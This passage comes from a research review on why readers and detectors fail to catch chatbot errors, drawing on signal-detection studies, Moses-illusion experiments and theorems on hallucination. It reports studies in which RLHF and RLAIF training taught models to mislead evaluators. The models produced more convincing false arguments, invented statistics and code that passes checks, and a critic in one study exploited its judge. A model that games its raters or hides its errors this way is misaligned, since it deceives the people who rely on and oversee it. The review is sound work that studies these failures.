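For expected answers, *d′* is 1.28 − 0.84 = 0.44. For unexpected answers, it is 0.25 − (−0.84) = 1.09. The corresponding AUROCs are about 0.62 and 0.78.

If the reader had only lowered the threshold for expected answers and *d′* had stayed at 1.09, accepting 90% of the true ones would have meant accepting 57% of the false ones. The lower threshold therefore explains the rise in false answers accepted from 20% to 57%, and a poorer ability to tell true answers from false ones explains the rise from 57% to 80%.

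Advice to be more suspicious raises the reader's threshold for accepting an answer, so the reader also rejects more true answers. To accept only 20% of the false expected answers, this reader would have to reject about two thirds of the true ones. Raising *d′* requires better evidence or better use of what the reader already knows.

### Small errors and large ones

Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, tested how well people judge genuine answers and answers with minor or major errors, all written by GPT-3.5. The experiment with Google results described earlier came after this study and used the same three kinds of answer. Each of 419 US participants rated the accuracy of 18 answers, six of each kind, from 1 to 5. For about half of them, every answer came with a warning that it might contain inaccurate information.

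| | Genuine answer | Minor error | Major error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating, no warning | 3.97 | 3.27 | 2.56 |
| Average rating, with warning | 4.00 | 3.13 | 2.30 |
| Judged correctly, no warning | 72.5% | 25.3% | 48.4% |
| Judged correctly, with warning | 72.1% | 31.8% | 57.4% |

The researchers counted "unsure" judgments separately, and these made up 19 to 25% of each group, so the low figures for errors don't mean that participants believed all the rest. Without a warning, participants accepted about 50% of the answers with minor errors and 27% of those with major ones.

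Warnings lowered participants' ratings of false answers but had no significant effect on their ratings of genuine ones. If "unsure" counts as not accepting, *d′* estimated from the pooled figures rose from about 0.6 to 0.7 for minor errors and from 1.2 to 1.3 for major ones. The warnings therefore made participants slightly better at telling true from false, rather than just more suspicious, but they still accepted 46% of the answers with minor errors.

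Some of the minor errors may have misled readers because they matched popular beliefs. The genuine answer about Napoleon gives his height as about 5 feet 6.5 inches, only slightly below average. The version with a minor error makes him 5 feet 4 inches and "notably shorter" than other men, which matches the popular myth. The version with a major error makes him 7 feet 2 inches.

But other minor errors contradict common belief, such as the claim that the sun looks pale violet from space. The major errors were also worded more sensationally. The version with a neon green sun, for example, describes the colour as a secret that space agencies guard closely. Nahar and colleagues did not measure what participants believed beforehand, so we can't tell from the study how much of the difference is due to belief.

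### Errors that readers know enough to catch

Erickson and Mattson described a related failure, the Moses illusion, in 1981. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two", although they know that the Ark was Noah's. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* reports that participants gave the expected answer to an average of 52.3% of four such questions, even after being told that some questions might be unanswerable. When participants had to mark statements true or false instead, the rate was still 26.5%. Participants in both experiments had the knowledge they needed to notice the errors.

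Vanderbilt University's *Fact or fake* (2020) calls such lapses knowledge neglect, meaning that people know the relevant facts but don't use them to spot incorrect information. It reports a study in which Duke undergraduates missed the error in 41% of similar questions, even though the researchers included only students who could later give the correct fact.

Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996), in *Partial matching in the Moses illusion*, review earlier experiments that ruled out several explanations for why people miss errors in questions. People find it harder to report errors than to ignore them, so they are not just politely answering the question they think the experimenter meant. They spend at least as long reading the wrong word when they miss the error as when they catch it, so they are not skipping it. Studying the correct facts beforehand made people faster and more accurate at answering,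 but no better at detecting the errors.

The remaining explanation is partial matching, in which a reader compares a sentence with memory only approximately and accepts it if enough features overlap. Moses and Noah are both old men with beards in biblical stories about water. Richard Nixon does not fit this description, so a question about Nixon's Ark would fool nobody. *Moses Illusions, Fast and Slow* (2025) adds that people can have both a correct and an incorrect intuition about the same question, and that their response depends on how the two interact.

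Approximate matching is usually efficient, because people seldom encounter a fact again in the exact words in which they learned it. Kamas and colleagues mention a mnemonist, S., who remembered things exactly as he had encountered them and had difficulty recognising faces because people's expressions kept changing.

Kamas and colleagues then used signal detection to test whether people could get better at catching the errors. Their measure of ability, *A′*, is on the same scale as AUROC. The table compares the main conditions in three of their experiments.

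| Condition | Errors caught | Sound questions wrongly rejected | *A′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer questions and watch for errors | 40% | 5% | 0.792 |
| Only watch for errors | 62% | 11% | 0.827 |
| Key word in ordinary type | 48% | 4% | 0.791 |
| Key word in capitals | 62% | 9% | 0.831 |
| After an unrelated question | 47% | 4% | 0.792 |
| After a question about a distinguishing feature | 59% | 3% | 0.836 |

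People who only had to watch for errors caught many more of them, but they also rejected more sound questions, and the difference in *A′*, which measures the ability to tell flawed questions from sound ones, was not statistically significant. Capital letters improved this ability but also made people readier to object. Before the question about the Ark, some participants answered "What sea did Moses part?", which draws attention to something true of Moses but not of Noah. This was the only change that improved ability without significantly shifting people's readiness to object. A question about something the two have in common did not help.

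Kamas and colleagues conclude that attention to the whole word does little and that attention to its distinguishing features matters more, but the evidence for this contrast is weaker than their conclusion suggests. *A′* rose by 0.035 when people only watched for errors, nearly as much as the significant gains of 0.040 and 0.044 in the other experiments. The 0.035 gain came from comparing two groups of people, while the other experiments compared the same people under different conditions, which makes a small gain easier to detect.

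Someone reading a chatbot's answer may still benefit more from asking a specific question than from resolving to read carefully. For example, asking what else a named person is known for could expose a wrong name that rereading would not. None of these experiments tested this with chatbot answers.

Missing an error can also affect what people say later. In another experiment from the same laboratory, participants who had seen a question with the wrong name gave that name 13.8% of the time when asked for the fact directly, compared with 2.7% of the time for participants who had seen the correct name. A reader who overlooks a chatbot's mistake may therefore repeat it a few minutes later, despite having known the correct fact.

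Repetition also makes false claims more believable. *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015) reviews evidence that people find repeated statements easier to process than new ones and judge them truer. As its title indicates, this can happen even when people know the correct fact. Age may make a difference. *Competing cues* (Brashier, Umanath and colleagues, 2017) found that older adults relied on their knowledge when a false statement felt familiar. Readers may be more likely to believe a common myth from a chatbot because they have already heard it many times.

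In *Memory and the Moses illusion*, Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh (2010) found that people were better at catching errors when errors were more common. If the same holds for people reading chatbot output, they could become worse at catching the remaining errors as models become more accurate.

Strong beliefs may even keep readers from noticing contradictions within a text, which were one of the more useful cues in the Theta experiment. In *Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text*, many readers of short paragraphs failed to notice that two statements conflicted. Afterwards, they often recalled only one of the statements or neither, or explained the conflict away. The researchers reproduced these results with a computer model in which readers held too strongly to their prior beliefs or to their overall interpretation of the text. This makes it plausible, but doesn't show, that the readers'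 beliefs caused them to miss the contradictions.

### Chatbots that agree with the user

*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that users may be more likely to accept fabricated content that matches their beliefs, but it is a survey and does not test the idea. Few experiments test it directly, and the available ones each cover only part of the question.

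In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) varied whether an AI agreed with the user. Each of 81 participants read eight descriptions of a patient's symptoms, chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence. A recorded voice, which they took to be an AI's, then either confirmed their choice or recommended another, with a short explanation. Participants changed their diagnosis in 1.2% of trials after confirmation and 45.7% after contradiction. Their confidence rose after confirmation but changed little after contradiction. Whether the voice sounded human or mechanical made no significant difference.

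Some of this gap would appear even among unbiased people, because advice that agrees with a diagnosis gives nobody a reason to change it. People also often gave up their own view when the AI disagreed. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues did not score the diagnoses for correctness, so the experiment measures how readily people accept advice, not how well they tell good advice from bad.

A similar preference appears in discussions of opinions. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), participants gave an average trust rating of 5.17 to a chatbot that reinforced their opinion and 4.56 to one that opposed it. A balanced chatbot scored 5.49, so trust didn't depend on agreement alone. Unlike factual claims, opinions may have no correct answer for participants to recognise.

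*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) varied whether a chatbot was right. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with the chatbot, which was instructed to argue for a particular answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust a consistently right chatbot 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the wrong chatbot persuaded them 48% of the time and the right one 38%.

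Arguing for the truth gave the chatbot an advantage only when participants had been very confident in their own answer. This may be partly because Jones and colleagues deliberately picked difficult questions. In a preliminary study, 90 students got only 47% of them right, slightly worse than guessing. People whose beliefs are no more accurate than chance can't use them to judge an argument. The result may be different on subjects that people know well.

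Readers can also be wrong about whether an answer agrees with them. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), people who were less certain about a claim beforehand more often misread the AI's position on it. Participants' beliefs moved away from the AI's position in 19.3% of all trials. This happened in about 75% of trials where they had misread the position and 13% where they had not.

To measure both readiness and ability, researchers would have to record each person's beliefs first and then show them true and false answers, some matching those beliefs and some not. But on a factual question, an answer that matches a belief is true only if the belief is true, so readers can't tell from the match alone whether the answer is true.

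Readers would need some other sign, such as how firmly they hold the belief or whether the details make sense. If *d′* were lower for expected answers, people might be examining those answers less carefully. Or people might have held the false beliefs in the test with unusual confidence, so researchers would also need to match the beliefs for confidence.

### Whether expertise helps

Experts know more facts, so they should catch more errors. But they also have firmer expectations, which could make errors that fit those expectations harder to notice.

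*MEDHALU* (Agarwal, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared how well 30 people with health or medical degrees and 30 laypeople judged 500 answers to health questions. Three members of each group judged each answer. GPT-3.5 wrote the false answers on instruction, using three kinds of error: straying from the question, contradicting itself or contradicting established facts. The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for false and sound answers.

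| Source of the questions | Experts | Laypeople | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthQA (written by medical experts) | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| LiveQA (questions from the public, often long) | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| MedicationQA (questions from the public about medicines) | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

Experts did better than laypeople on all three sets, but only slightly on LiveQA, where even the experts scored low. GPT-4 is an old model, so its scores are weak evidence about current ones. The model did best on answers that contradicted themselves, which a judge can recognise without medical knowledge.

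The published accuracy and recall figures for HealthQA can roughly separate readers' readiness to accept answers from their ability to tell true from false, if the sample had the same mix of answers as the full set. Both groups accepted about 90% of sound answers, but laypeople accepted about 40% of false ones and experts about 20%. These rates imply a *d′* of about 1.6 for laypeople and 2 for experts, so the experts were better at telling true from false, not just more suspicious.

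When Agarwal and colleagues asked the experts how they had identified errors, the experts mentioned looking things up on trusted health websites as well as using their own knowledge, so their advantage did not come only from what they remembered. A fairer test of knowledge would prevent both groups from looking anything up.

According to one of the false answers, pneumonia is caused mainly by long exposure to the cold, and dairy products contribute by causing mucus to build up in the lungs. Many people have heard that cold weather makes them ill, so this answer could confirm a layperson's belief while contradicting an expert's, which may put laypeople at a disadvantage in spotting the error. The study does not report how each group judged this answer.

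In *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, Cantor and Marsh (2017) gave graduate students in biology and history questions from both fields, some of which contained errors. One was about the US state where the forty-niners searched for oil, although they were searching for gold. The students missed fewer errors in their own field and were less likely to repeat them later. Expertise reduced knowledge neglect, but the students still missed some errors, even when the wrong words were in bold and underlined.

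Knowing about deception in general may also help. In the JudgeGPT study, people familiar with fake news judged legitimacy somewhat better. But familiarity with a field can mislead readers, for example when fabricated references name prominent scholars.

The best evidence that experts' own mistakes can make them trust an AI's mistakes comes from a study of medical images. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), 28 pathology professionals estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, they judged the same images again with estimates from a real AI model, which was quite accurate on about half the images. The researchers modelled each final estimate as a weighted combination of the person's first estimate and the AI's.

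Participants relied more on the AI when it shared their error, which Rosbach and colleagues call false confirmation. When the AI's and the person's estimates were within 15 percentage points of each other and wrong in the same direction, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.60 and the person's own 0.25. When the estimates were further apart, the weights were 0.43 and 0.47.

The analysis probably exaggerates the effect. It included only cases in which the final estimate was wrong, so it left out every case in which an expert saw the shared error and corrected it. When two estimates are close, it is also hard to determine statistically how much weight each received. Time pressure made participants rely more on the AI overall but appeared to weaken the link between agreement and reliance.

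Rosbach and colleagues also describe two studies in which professionals judged cases instead of estimating percentages. Bashkirova and Krpan found that psychologists who rated their own expertise more highly were more sceptical of AI suggestions that differed from their opinion. Such scepticism protects experts when they are right but makes them harder to correct when they are wrong. In a study by Rosenbacke, physicians assessed the risk of recurring ear infections with help from an AI. Almost none of them changed an incorrect diagnosis after the AI confirmed it, and these cases made up two thirds of the study's errors.

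## Why errors that fit expectations leave few marks in the text

Errors that fit expectations are hard to detect partly because of what readers believe, and partly because such errors tend to leave few useful cues in the text. A cue is useful to the extent that it is more common in fabrications than in genuine answers. If nothing in the text distinguished a fabrication from a genuine answer, even a reader with no expectations about the subject would miss it.

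### What a cue is worth

The likelihood ratio of a cue is the share of fabrications that have it, divided by the share of genuine answers that have it. Bayes' rule then gives

*odds of fabrication with the cue* = *odds without looking* × *likelihood ratio*

If one answer in ten is fabricated, the odds of fabrication are 1 to 9. A cue that appears in 60% of fabrications and 20% of genuine answers has a likelihood ratio of 3, so it raises the odds to 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. If the cue instead appears in 22% of fabrications and 20% of genuine answers, the ratio is 1.1 and the probability rises only from 10% to about 11%. As detectors, the two cues would have AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.51.

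Weak cues can add up, because the ratios of independent cues multiply. But it takes 12 independent cues with a ratio of 1.1 to make an answer as suspicious as one cue with a ratio of 3 would. Cues in real text also overlap. Long answers have more citations, for example, so counting both length and citations as warnings would partly count the same evidence twice.

Weak cues are also hard to learn from experience. By the usual sample-size formula, a reader would need about 20 checked fabrications and 20 checked genuine answers for a good chance of noticing the stronger cue, and about 6,500 of each for the weaker one.

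Better software cannot make up for a lack of marks in the text. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) treats detection as a statistical hypothesis test. For such tests, the Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that, at any given rate of false alarms, no detector catches more fabrications than one that flags the answers with the highest likelihood ratios. Here, the likelihood ratio is how probable the text is if the answer is fabricated, divided by how probable it is if the answer is accurate. If this ratio is close to 1 for every answer, even the best text-only detector will do little better than chance.

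### Models write what is likely

Ratios are near 1 partly because a model produces likely text whether or not it has learned the answer. If it picks all dates equally often when it guesses a birthday, "15 June" will be as common among its wrong answers as among its right ones, a ratio of exactly 1. If it guessed 1 January too often, that date would be a weak cue that the answer is wrong.

Other errors occur because a strong association outweighs a detail in the question. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, which is good advice for most trips that short, but the car has to be there to be washed. On 500 everyday questions of this kind, four models had error rates between 3.6% and 36.4%.

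Hu and colleagues explain such errors as a competition between two associations that the model learned in training. In simplified form, their theorem is

*P*(tempting answer) / *P*(right answer) ≳ *frequency of the tempting association* / *frequency of the right one*

The theorem assumes that the wording of the question does not change the relative weight of the two associations. This is a strong assumption, since models often respond to wording, and Hu and colleagues present it as a special case. They also could not measure the frequencies, because they had no access to the training data of the commercial models they tested.

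Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, tested the role of frequency more directly by further training three open models on 50 pairs of fictional people. They varied how often the models saw one of the facts and measured how strongly it then pulled the models towards one person over the other. From the lowest to the highest exposure, the pull grew from 0.013 to 0.564 for Ministral-3 and from 0.028 to 0.232 for Qwen2.5, but only from 0.002 to 0.064 for Llama-3.2. Frequency can therefore shift a model's answers, though the size of the shift varies widely between models.

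Readers learn associations from much of the same text that models are trained on, so an answer that a model assigns a high probability will often seem likely to readers too. Examples include within-frame errors and the misconceptions in TruthfulQA, which tended to get higher similarity scores than the true answers.

### Filters remove the errors that look wrong

Using a cue to remove fabrications makes the cue less useful to the next reader. Suppose an editor receives 1,000 answers in which the stronger cue from the example applies. The editor checks every answer that has the cue and removes 49 of the 60 fabrications among them.

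| | Before the editor | After the editor |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated, with the cue | 60 | 11 |
| Fabricated, without the cue | 40 | 40 |
| Genuine, with the cue | 180 | 180 |
| Genuine, without the cue | 720 | 720 |
| Likelihood ratio of the cue | 3 | 1.08 |
| Fabricated share of all answers | 10% | 5.4% |
| Fabricated share of answers with the cue | 25% | 5.8% |

The editor has nearly halved the number of fabrications, which is a benefit, but readers who know the cue now gain almost nothing from it. If the editor had removed more than 50 of the 60, the cue would have become a sign that an answer is genuine.

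How much this happens depends on how well people filter out errors. Editors seem to miss most invented references at present, since most of those that Zhao and colleagues traced from bioRxiv preprints remained in the published papers. Authors may remove more before they submit, but none of the audits measured that.

### Training on human approval

Developers can build a similar filter into the model itself. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer trains the first model to score highly on those predictions. Raters lower an answer's score only for errors they notice, so training can reduce those errors without reducing the ones they miss.

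Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two small models. One answered two-option questions about long stories and argued for its choice, and the other wrote Python programs. For the stories, they used two reward models, one trained on ratings of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from the website Chatbot Arena. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

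The researchers then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge the outputs, giving them 3 minutes for each story question and 10 minutes for each program. The last column covers questions the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Judgments that were wrong | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific ratings | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
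| Stories, general preferences | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The outputs were hardly more correct after training. The evaluators used the full three minutes on the stories and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they were no lazier than before.

The kinds of error also changed after RLHF. Before it, the story model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Its false arguments then became more consistent, so readers lost one of the few cues that had helped people in the Theta experiment. The model fabricated evidence both before and after RLHF, but the later fabrications, such as invented statistics supporting the wrong answer, were more convincing. Incorrect programs written after RLHF had fewer obvious bugs and often passed every test the students wrote.

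Later work casts doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code cut the stories so short that 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the stories at all, so they could only score arguments on whether they sounded good, and the model could not learn to answer correctly. Wen's team replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because people under time pressure can't read everything either, but their paper does not mention this.

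Chandna and colleagues reran the general-preferences version with full stories and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. They did not rerun the other two versions or repeat the human study. RLHF can therefore make a model more accurate on this task, but the rerun does not show whether the remaining errors were easier or harder to see.

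The problem can also arise when the judge has all the information it needs. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, using a weaker Gemini model's verdicts as the reward. The judge saw the whole question and solution. During training, it approved more solutions, but fewer of them were right and its verdicts tracked the truth less closely.

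Adding a critic that argued against each solution kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer and raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. But the critic could exploit the judge too, and it won almost every debate by writing long critiques until the researchers limited their length. This is good evidence that training against a weak judge can hide errors from that judge, although the judge was a model and the errors were mathematical.

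Training can also add suspicious language. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF increased both evaluators' satisfaction and the rate of weasel words, empty rhetoric and unverified claims. These help a reader identify false answers only if they became more common in false answers than in true ones, which a rise in their overall rate doesn't show.

### When confidence stops marking errors

Post-training can weaken signals that readers never see. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared five open models before and after post-training on about 22,000 trivia questions. They counted an answer as highly confident if the model gave its words an average probability of at least 95%. For Qwen3-8B, the published counts give these shares:

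| | Highly confident share of right answers | Highly confident share of wrong answers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 18.5% | 0.4% | 44 |
| After post-training | 60.8% | 12.8% | 4.7 |

After post-training, high confidence was still a sign that an answer was right, but a much weaker one. Across the five models, the number of highly confident errors grew by a factor of 10 to 35. Part of the increase came from the chat format in which people normally use the trained models. In a separate comparison of three models without that format, such errors were still 4 to 14 times as common as before post-training.

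Repeated sampling often failed to expose these errors, because 68.4% stayed the same when the researchers sampled ten more answers. The AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 before post-training to 0.51 after. That drop may not be typical, since semantic entropy worked much better on the two small models in *The Illusion of Progress*.

### Generating true statements and recognising them

A theorem by Kalai and colleagues helps explain which errors remain after a model's initial training on text. It compares the model's errors with its performance on an imaginary test called Is-It-Valid. Half of the test items are statements from the training text, which the theorem assumes to be free of errors, and half are errors picked at random from all the plausible ones. If there are *E* plausible errors, the model classifies a statement as valid when it gives that statement a probability above 1/*E*.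 With *V* valid statements,

*error rate in generation* ≥ 2 × *error rate on the test* − *V*/*E* − *δ*

Here *δ* measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it classifies as valid and their share of the training text.

The proof considers the two ways of failing the test:

1. The model classifies an error as valid. It must then give that error a probability above 1/*E*, so it will sometimes generate it.
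2. The model classifies a true statement as invalid. If the model is calibrated, the statements it classifies as invalid have the same total probability in its output as in the training text. True statements can account for at most *V*/*E* of that probability, because each has at most 1/*E*. The rest must belong to errors.

The factor of 2 comes from each kind of item making up half the test. For a birthday question there are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so *V*/*E* is about 0.5%. A model with a 10% error rate on the test and a *δ* of 1% must therefore give a wrong date at least 18% of the time.

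For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the minimum error rate depends on the share of facts that appear only once in training. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. The exact bound is lower by a correction that shrinks as the training data grows, from about 12 percentage points with a million examples to 1.5 with 100 million.

Models learn to avoid errors that break a pattern. Kalai and colleagues contrast "Greatings. How kan eye help?" with a false statement that Colin Merivale's birthday is 29 August. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn and a reader can check by eye, but no such pattern predicts a person's birthday. The errors that are hardest for a model to avoid are therefore also among those that look most normal.

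The theorem limits how well a model can avoid errors, not how well someone else can detect them. The proof classifies statements using the model's own probabilities, but a clerk with the birth records could sort the same statements perfectly. Errors are not inevitable either, since a model that answered only from a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would make none, though it would not be calibrated in the sense the theorem requires. Post-training can also break calibration.

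Kalai and colleagues suggest changing how tests score a refusal to answer. Test designers could instruct the model to answer only if it is more than 90% confident, then deduct nine points for a wrong answer and give one for a right answer. Guessing would raise the expected score only above that level of confidence. If models learned to follow such instructions, readers would learn more from whether a model says "I don't know".

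### Learning to detect errors from true statements alone

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, study a detector that has a list of possible worlds, each defined by the statements that are true in it. The detector receives true statements from the actual world one at a time and can check which statements the language model would produce. It succeeds if, after some finite time, its verdict on whether the model ever produces a false statement is correct and no longer changes.

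They prove that this is possible only if the detector could also work out from true statements alone which world it is in, which it cannot do for most collections of worlds. For example, suppose a model makes an endless series of claims, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In one possible world they are all true. In the others, only the first *n* are true, with a different *n* for each world.

An opponent shows the detector only true claims, starting with claim 1 again and again. If only claim 1 is true, the model hallucinates, so a successful detector must eventually raise the alarm. The opponent then shows claim 2 until the detector raises the alarm again, then claim 3, and so on forever. Every claim eventually appears, so all of them are true, and the detector has raised infinitely many false alarms because it could never tell a false claim from a true one it hadn't seen yet.

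(The paper's own example is mistaken. It uses worlds made up of the multiples of 1, 2, 3 and so on, and concludes that detection is impossible there. But the smallest number the detector sees will eventually identify the world. The general theorem does not depend on this example.)

A detector that also receives false statements labelled as false can always succeed. It raises the alarm whenever the model would produce a statement on the false list. This is closer to lookup than to recognising falsehood, because the detector never catches an error that nobody has labelled. Karbasi and colleagues do not establish how many labels a detector would need, and they assume that every label is correct. In Wen's experiment, where people had only minutes to judge each output, many of the labels were wrong.

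The impossibility result also concerns a detector that must judge everything the model might produce without error, given unlimited time and computing power. The theorem does not rule out a detector that is right about most answers, which can still be useful, or one with outside knowledge, since a database or an expert supplies the information that true examples lack. The statements in the proof have no length, tone or format, so the theorem does not directly limit what surface cues can reveal.

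### Choosing between two similar scientists

Scientist QA, a set of 2,925 questions by Hu and colleagues, shows how much outside evidence can add. For each question, they picked two scientists with similar Wikipedia profiles and had Gemini describe someone who could be either, then add one fact that ruled one out. The model being tested is given the description and must choose between the two names. The wrong answer names a real scientist who fits nearly everything in the question, so nothing about the answer looks false.

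Eight configurations of GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek chose the wrong scientist in 2.5% to 37.2% of cases. Missing knowledge explained only some of these errors. When asked about the decisive fact separately for each scientist, Claude Sonnet 4.6, at its low thinking setting, answered both questions correctly 76% of the time, but it still picked the wrong scientist in 19% of those cases. Every configuration made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, so fame did not explain the errors.

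Hu and colleagues tested whether several detectors could catch such errors in the answers of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The last column covers questions for which the model knew the relevant facts about both scientists.

| Detector | What it uses | AUROC, all questions | AUROC, facts known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Repeated answers | 0.528 | 0.518 |
| SelfCheckGPT | Repeated answers | 0.580 | 0.593 |
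| SAPLMA | Internal states | 0.657 | 0.671 |
| MiniCheck, unilateral | Scientists' profiles | 0.809 | 0.717 |
| MiniCheck, contrastive | Scientists' profiles | 0.987 | 0.926 |

MiniCheck is a model that judges whether a document supports a claim. The contrastive version presumably compares how well the evidence supports each of the two scientists. That would explain its advantage, because the wrong scientist's profile also supports most of the description.

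Semantic entropy did little better than chance because the model tended to repeat its wrong answers. As Hu and colleagues point out, the gap between 0.528 and 0.987 does not mean that one algorithm is that much better than the other. The contrastive checker had the profiles that the researchers had used to build the questions, while the model had answered without them. The task is mostly reading when the right documents are available. When the larger models received the same profiles before answering, six of the eight configurations made no errors, and the worst had an error rate of 3.4%.

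Finding those documents is harder outside the experiment, because a user who asks an open question and gets one name doesn't know which other scientist to compare it with. Hu and colleagues chose the pairs for their similarity, so errors in ordinary use may leave more traces than these did.

The checker did much worse on other tasks. Tong and colleagues report that the contrastive version had an AUROC of 0.823 on TriviaQA, 0.526 on DROP (questions about a passage that often require arithmetic), and 0.506 on GSM8K (school mathematics problems). The checker did not have the purpose-built profiles on these sets. In a mathematics problem, the error may also be in a calculation step that no document describes.

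These errors can also be detected without outside evidence. Tong and colleagues built a detector that removes the most influential phrase from a question and measures how the model's preference between two answers changes. If a misleading association caused the error, removing the phrase that triggered it should shift the preference toward the right answer. The detector reached an AUROC of 0.794 on all of Scientist QA and 0.910 where the model had learned the facts, without using the profiles. It needs the model's probabilities and a rival answer to compare, and a reader can't get either from the answer alone.
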